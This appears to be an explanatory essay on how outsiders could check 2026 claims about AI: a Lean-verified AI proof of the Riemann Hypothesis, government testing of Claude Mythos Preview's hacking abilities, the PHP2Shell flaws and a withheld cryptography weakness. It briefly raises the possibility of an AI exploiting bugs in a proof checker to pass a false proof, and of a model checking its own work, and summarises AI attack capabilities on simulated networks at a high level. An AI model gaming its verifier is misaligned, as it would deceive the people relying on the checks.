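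The first reactions to the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis were cautious. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) called it "Huge news, if true". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit flaws in Lean to "prove" something false, but he saw no sign that this had happened and bet that the proof would stand. He noted that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed a retraction so far, while several without a Lean proof had.

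The Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, its main mathematics library, said the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean community blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they had checked.

1. The statement was correct. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a statement without a proof, and experts had vetted it.
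2. The code worked. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proved the right thing. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.
4. The reasoning was valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted every step.

By that evening Andrew Sutherland of MIT had posted some of these results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with instructions for repeating the checks. One checker took 28 minutes on a large machine, and another took just over three minutes.

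### Why the sender hardly matters

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Anthropic's financial interest was therefore no reason to doubt the theorem, and if OpenAI had submitted the same proof, its false claim of October 2025 would have been no reason to doubt it either. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, an outside test that almost never passes a false claim can overcome nearly any starting doubt. Someone who gave the proof a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, and thought the combined checks would accept a false proof one time in a million, should end up about 99.9% sure it is correct (the first two figures are invented).

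Mathematicians still have to trust the programs that check a proof, but they no longer have to trust whoever sent it. In August 2026 Lean's developers had to repair errors in its kernel, and AI systems have become good at finding such errors. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described the response in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean now comes with several independently written checkers, because they are unlikely to share the same bug. One of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent and the software running it works properly.

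Claude wrote con-leche under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland used Claude to run his checks. Anthropic's model therefore helped check its own work, which would be a serious concern if con-leche were the only checker. But Lean's official kernel and nanoda, another separately written program, also accepted the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

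Lean can't check who had the ideas. Alpöge wrote that he guided Claude to the right setting and that it "far outpaced" him near the end. That is plausible, but he is an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic product. His reputation matters as much as ever for judging how much of the proof was Claude's, or how many attempts failed first.

### What the sceptics objected to

In October 2025 sceptics correctly said that the claimed result had not happened. The last important objection of that kind to the Riemann proof lasted about a day. On 20 November, before the Lean community's announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. It also made two complaints that the checks could not resolve: that no human could reasonably claim to understand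 the document, and that AI companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity for the superintelligence that they wish to build".

The complaint about publicity concerns the companies' motives and power. It has no bearing on whether Claude can prove theorems, because a correct proof can also be excellent publicity. The association calls such programs "instruments of power" and fears that their uncontrolled growth threatens society, so it does not treat the technology as empty hype. Its view is much closer to that of the people giving the warnings than to that of those who dismiss them as sales talk.

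De Toffoli and Duede develop the complaint about understanding in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof lets mathematicians see for themselves why something is true, share its ideas and build on them, while a proof that only a computer can follow leaves people relying on the computer. Claude's result may not be a "proof" in this sense, but it still showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew for certain before November.

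Mathematicians also object to how AI companies behave. In June an interdisciplinary group drew up the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines for using AI in mathematics that call for open science and human authorship. According to De Toffoli and Duede, many people think AI firms have ignored several of them. A company can break all of the guidelines and still have a correct proof.

The complaint about understanding is partly about capability, since the 250,000 pages of "slop" suggest that Claude was much better at finding the argument than at explaining it. That gap may be closing. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. All six kernels used in the final check accepted it, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*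 (2026). Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, had also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, though it relies on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to absorb the ideas, so it seems premature to dismiss the proof as "empty".

The sceptics are different people, and some had asked about understanding all along, so it would be unfair to accuse them of changing their standards. Bloom asked whether the May result had taught mathematicians anything new, and answered with "a moderated yes". But outsiders who notice only that mathematicians are still complaining could easily think the result itself is in doubt. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to pay. That isn't a sign of doubt about the proof either, since its president told the BBC that the institute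 had written the rules before AI could do such things, as Forshaw reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026).

### Whether the proof was a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which nobody could make into a bomb yet, although the same process might soon produce material that would work. He added that a week earlier, forecasters had still put the date of a proof at 2035.

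The surprise was real, although the Metaculus forecast of 2035 probably exaggerates it. Mowshowitz points out that many people on the forecasting site do not keep their estimates up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier. But other forecasts also missed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

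It is harder to establish that people had named the problem as a warning sign more often than any other. Yudkowsky's post gives no examples. Williams mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system turns the solar system into a computer to work on the hypothesis. That story is about a harmless goal leading to a catastrophe, and Bostrom could have made the same point with another difficult problem. Yudkowsky is more convincing when he says that the proof answers an earlier doubt. After the unit distance result, people could still suspect that AI companies were choosing famous problems that happened to suit their models, but that is hard to say about the most famous problem of all.

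One argument against reading much into the proof is that computers can check proofs without human help. This let people trust the result quickly, but it also lets a model learn from its successes and failures over millions of attempts, which is impossible in subjects where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, so the same systems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

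This objection applies to a broader claim than the one Yudkowsky makes. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he worries because that includes making better AI. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of AI research is easy to test. A researcher can measure whether a new training method raises a model's score, but the experiment may take weeks and a lot of computing power, and a higher score does not always mean a more useful model. Checking a proof has neither problem. The Riemann result is good evidence that AI will improve rapidly at tasks with quick, reliable tests, but weaker evidence about AI research as a whole, and weaker still about abilities such as persuading people or running an organisation, which many stories of an AI takeover require.

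On one betting market, the implied chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

Breaking into computers is one dangerous ability that is often easy to test, because an attack either works or fails. De Moura wrote in October that AI agents had already become very effective at finding weaknesses in software, and his examples included the errors in Lean's kernel.

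## How the cybersecurity warnings of 2026 turned out

Anyone with a large enough computer can check a Lean proof, but a company that says its model can break into computers cannot safely publish all its evidence. Three warnings in 2026 differed greatly in how much outsiders had to rely on other people's checks. They concerned Claude Mythos Preview in April, the PHP programming language in October and cryptography in December.

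### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release on 7 April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in the model's ability to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. It gave about 50 companies access and launched Project Glasswing, in which partners use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for the work.

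Some critics called the restrictions overblown or a PR move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. They had some reason for suspicion, since Anthropic had said the model might cost five times as much as its Opus models. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's security testing around Glasswing, predicted that within a year Mythos would look "quite dumb" compared with newer models, some of which Anthropic would presumably sell. Whatever Anthropic's motives, people outside the company could test whether the model had the two skills.

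### What British government testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a practice system to retrieve something hidden there. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

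These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack on an organisation can take dozens of linked steps. So AISI also built "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system.

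A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and Cooling Tower in three, which made it the first model to complete both. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement exactly. A model with a steady 45% chance of success would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt trials, and six times or more in another quarter. But even one success shows that a model can do the task.

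AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, and that it was not yet known whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This doesn't prove that the model was too dangerous to release, though many real organisations have weak defences.

The AISI results are good evidence mainly because AISI does not sell the model, published the failures along with the successes, and had given the same tests to rival models. It had also committed to a forecast, estimating in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months and shortening this to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond the faster trend. AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

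### The early version that misled some critics

Sceptics noticed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe. If the two models were equally capable, Anthropic's alarm looked exaggerated.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published on 11 June, traces much of this argument to a mix-up between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, from partway through development, that was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. The critics had read the results correctly, but those results were for a model the partners were not using. AISI's first results also came from the weaker version, so a government test had unintentionally understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was giving to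 partners.

Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, since both scored close to the maximum. Harder tests released later showed the gap.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It put the April version of Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. At the earlier pace, companies would have reached the level of Mythos Preview in roughly November 2026. Even the low end of its range is ahead of the trend, so the model was a jump in capability. The estimate also suggests that withholding one model could give defenders only some months, because other companies would soon catch up.

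The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws they have been told about. Of the four tests that contributed most to the result, one was Anthropic's own and another used AISI's simulated networks, so the conclusion does not depend only on Anthropic's figures.

Sceptics had a stronger point about a different Anthropic test, which measured how often the model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The model succeeded 72% of the time, but without two of the bugs the figure fell to 4.4%. Most of the successes therefore came from the same two bugs, so 72% is a poor guide to how many different flaws the model can exploit. This gives Firefox's users little reassurance, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

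The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But the partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

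The sceptics' best case came from curl, a widely used code library. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. It thought the new model's advantage was more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, both of which save people a lot of time.

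Anthropic gave the security firm XBOW access to Mythos Preview, and ten of the firm's experts reached a similarly mixed verdict. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and XBOW called it "a major advance". But it was expensive, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

So Anthropic was right that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but it may have exaggerated how much better the model was at finding them. None of these tests could settle whether a general release in April would have caused serious harm.

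### Who acted before the checks

The Glasswing partners began work before AISI or Epoch AI had published anything. This carried little risk, because fixing a flaw is useful whichever model found it, and the partners could judge the warning for themselves as they worked. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as an elite security researcher, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the latest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. The partners had a conflict of interest, since Anthropic had chosen them and was subsidising the work, but they were also inspecting their own software and had good reason to want accurate answers.

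People without access were in a worse position. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was blocking access for China and apparently for the European Union. Officials there had to decide whether to prepare on the word of an American company, its customers and a British agency.

### The PHP flaws of October

PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains it, released emergency fixes for two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. The foundation rated each 9.2 out of 10 for severity, because an attacker who exploited them could take control of the computer running a website.

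*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 that were more than a decade old, but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team called Calif built working attacks with the help of AI. This matches Epoch AI's finding about Mythos Preview, since people had already found the bugs and only the attacks were new.

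The researchers and the foundation spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts. Whittaker thought the secrecy had largely held, though *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it broke more than six hours before the planned release. Dan Lorenc, who shipped repaired software early, said his team had found the same flaw in one night with an AI model. The team already knew that something was wrong with PHP, which made the search much easier, but by then attackers may have known it too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the fixes.

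Many site owners acted right away. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the forum Something Awful closed. The bookmarking service Pinboard and a wiki that explains the web comic xkcd went offline. The Internet Archive also went offline briefly, and its staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that banks and airlines in Japan took services offline.

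Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks, but on a researcher's decoy servers. The mass break-ins that Whittaker and many other experts had expected did not happen.

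### The preparedness paradox

People who remember the October alarm as false may be right, or they may have been protected by those who took it seriously. The better preparation works, the less evidence remains that it was needed, so an effective warning ends up looking like a false alarm. This is called the preparedness paradox.

The usual example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many old programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years repairing them, little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded the fuss had been pointless. Mowshowitz made the comparison two days after the PHP fixes came out, writing that things could have gone very badly, as they could have with Y2K if nobody had done the work.

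A calm outcome can't show whether preparation prevented harm, but comparing those who prepared with those who didn't might. If preparation did prevent it, those who didn't prepare should have suffered. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data has leaked, made this argument about PHP. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, pointed out that a huge number of websites are unmaintained, and that attackers could have broken into them at will if the flaws had been easy to exploit. It took him days to find a single break-in reliably traced to PHP2Shell. He concluded that people taking the warning seriously could not be the only reason for the mild outcome.

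Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 million servers got the fix and 2 million did not. If attackers broke into one in a thousand of the unfixed servers, there would be 2,000 break-ins, and the fix probably prevented about 8,000 more. If they broke into almost none of the unfixed servers, the fix prevented almost no break-ins.

The calculation assumes that the neglected servers were in as much danger as the patched ones would have been without the fix. There are several reasons to doubt this. The plan was to protect the largest hosts before the announcement, and a host can repair the computer under a neglected website without the owner doing anything. The months of secrecy also protected everyone, including people who never heard of the flaws, because attackers had less time to exploit them. Whittaker, who was not replying to Hunt, says the coordinated release probably saved many servers.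 Hunt's unprepared sites therefore benefited from some of the preparation, so their survival does not show that it was useless.

Another difficulty is that Hunt wrote six days after the fixes came out. Whittaker warned that millions of sites and servers still needed them, and owners who have abandoned their websites are the least likely to notice a break-in.

Even so, Hunt seems to have been right about the main point. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said the flaws were "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit", and that planners had expected attackers to move much faster. Whittaker agrees that the flaws were hard to exploit and calls the outcome lucky. One researcher's team did build a working attack in less than a day, but one success by a skilled team doesn't show that criminals could succeed against millions of different servers.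 Both causes probably contributed to the calm, but nobody has measured how much each did.

The warning was too pessimistic in forecasting mass attacks, but its advice to install the fix was sound, because the flaws were real and attackers made millions of attempts to use them. The Japanese banks are harder to judge. They gave up some business to avoid a danger that proved smaller than it had looked, but they could not have known that on 21 October. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

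### The week before the cryptography statement

By the time Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on 5 December, the public had heard a week of warnings about two unrelated discoveries.

Rumours circulated for weeks before Anthropic published its cryptography papers on 30 November. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by AI company employees and alarmed chatter among cryptographers. The papers described a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards that unreleased models had found. The attack would require quantum computers that do not exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* that cryptographers considered the result real but theoretical. Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said it would not threaten today's encryption.

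Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to the post-quantum standards. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government about "some cryptographic systems currently in use". On the same day the NSA and two other American bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Garrett (2026) noted in *What do we do with keys?* that people had read the NSA's text to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended.

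The two official messages are compatible. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. A secret that must be kept for ten years can be at risk today even if nobody can break the encryption until 2030, while an ordinary bank payment is in no danger. But few people who saw the headlines would have worked that out. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Within hours of the NSA's warning, somebody moved the contents of four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the currency's first year, to safer addresses.

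In the joint statement, the companies tried to calm things down by saying that the weaknesses had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers of 30 November and lay in mathematics that had "always existed". After consulting the government about what to disclose, they withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact timing of the discoveries. Caputo and colleagues reported that an American official had told reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

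### What the government agencies add

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as the papers of 30 November, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

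Whitehouse does not work for an AI company and gains nothing from Anthropic's share offering. But he also said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who had made it should go to the NSA. He did not say that British cryptographers had checked the mathematics themselves, though they may well have. If they did not, the British confirmation only repeats the American one and is not independent evidence.

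The NSA's conduct is better evidence than its words. Part of its job is to read foreign communications, and a secret weakness in common encryption would help it do that. By urging a move to stronger standards, it gives up some of this advantage, which makes the advice more credible. It also told the operators of America's most sensitive systems to do a great deal of work. An agency with its own cryptographers would be unlikely to take either step on a company's word alone.

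Britain's response suggests less urgency. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional". Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish by the middle of 2027. Britain may be further along, since about 70% of its internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. Still, an agency that expected attacks within months would be unlikely to keep a four-year deadline.

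### Guesses about what is broken

Specialists tried to work out the missing details from the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) looked at which algorithms the agency still accepted as a stopgap and which it left out. Valsorda inferred that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, a very common family, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA, an older method, might be safe for now. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using either method was affected.

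Garrett urged more caution in reading the NSA's list, because the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, and leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. Despite the title of *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h admits to having "no idea" how badly the suspected algorithm has been weakened, since no public paper describes the problem. These are informed guesses, but they all start from the same few official pages, so their agreement adds little evidence.

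Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two results that Mythos had produced, one against a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one against a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discussed them at length the next day. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, could study the results themselves, while in December he and his colleagues had only official assurances.

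### The first sceptics

The sceptic Walsh (2026) wrote on 1 December, too early to be judging the discovery in the joint statement. In *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, he accused AI company employees of deliberately spreading ominous hints and objected that nothing practical had come of them. He was right about the papers of 30 November, and Anthropic itself had said that they had no practical consequences for today's security. He also pointed out that security staff had put off other work for a week to investigate rumours so that they could answer worried customers.

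The next day, the NSA warned about a different discovery. Walsh's doubts about the earlier claim were sound, but anyone who took his article as a reason to ignore the next announcement about AI and encryption would have ignored a warning backed by two governments. The employees who posted the hints share the blame, because they used up some of the public's patience just before the companies needed it.

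Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspected that the NSA had known of a weakness in elliptic curves for over a decade and went public only because AI models could now find it too. His main clue was that the algorithms the NSA approved for top-secret information in 2015 seem to remain secure despite the discovery. This is speculation, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. But if Wang were right, Whitehouse would be repeating what the NSA had told him, and the NSA would have a motive to keep its earlier knowledge secret. The weakness would still be just as dangerous, though the AI models' achievement would be less original.

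### Who could check, and how soon

| | Mythos Preview | PHP2Shell | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could check the claim | Government testers and about 50 companies | Anyone with the skill, once the fixes were out | Government agencies and perhaps a few briefed companies |
| How soon outsiders had evidence | Within about two months | Within a day | No date set |
| What people still had to take on trust | That a general release would have done serious harm | How far preparation explained the calm | Which algorithms are weak, how weak they are, and what the AI models contributed |

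Government testing was good verification for Mythos Preview because AISI published enough detail for others to dispute its findings. Readers could see the number of attempts, that the tests had no defenders, and which network the model failed to finish. They could also see the results change when a stronger version was tested. In December, the NSA and the NCSC gave only their conclusions. People who distrust AI companies can reasonably trust these agencies more, but they can't check the conclusions for themselves.

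Anthropic and OpenAI could prove more without publishing their methods. Outside cryptographers could give them a problem that should be impossible to solve in practice, and the companies could return the answer. This test would reveal which algorithm is weak, and the government may not want that known yet. It would also fail if the attack saves a lot of work but still takes too much computation to carry out. Another option is to publish the mathematics once most systems have moved off the weak algorithm.

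Organisations do not have to wait for that before switching, since they had to adopt the post-quantum standards anyway. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) and the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* both stress being able to replace one algorithm with another quickly. This suits a warning that names no algorithm, because it helps whichever one turns out to be weak.

If the switch goes well and no attack follows, the preparedness paradox will return and be harder to resolve. Some organisations will be late, as some website owners were in October. Stolen messages can be read in secret years afterwards, so an organisation may never find out that it was a victim, and the survival of those that were late might make the danger seem small.
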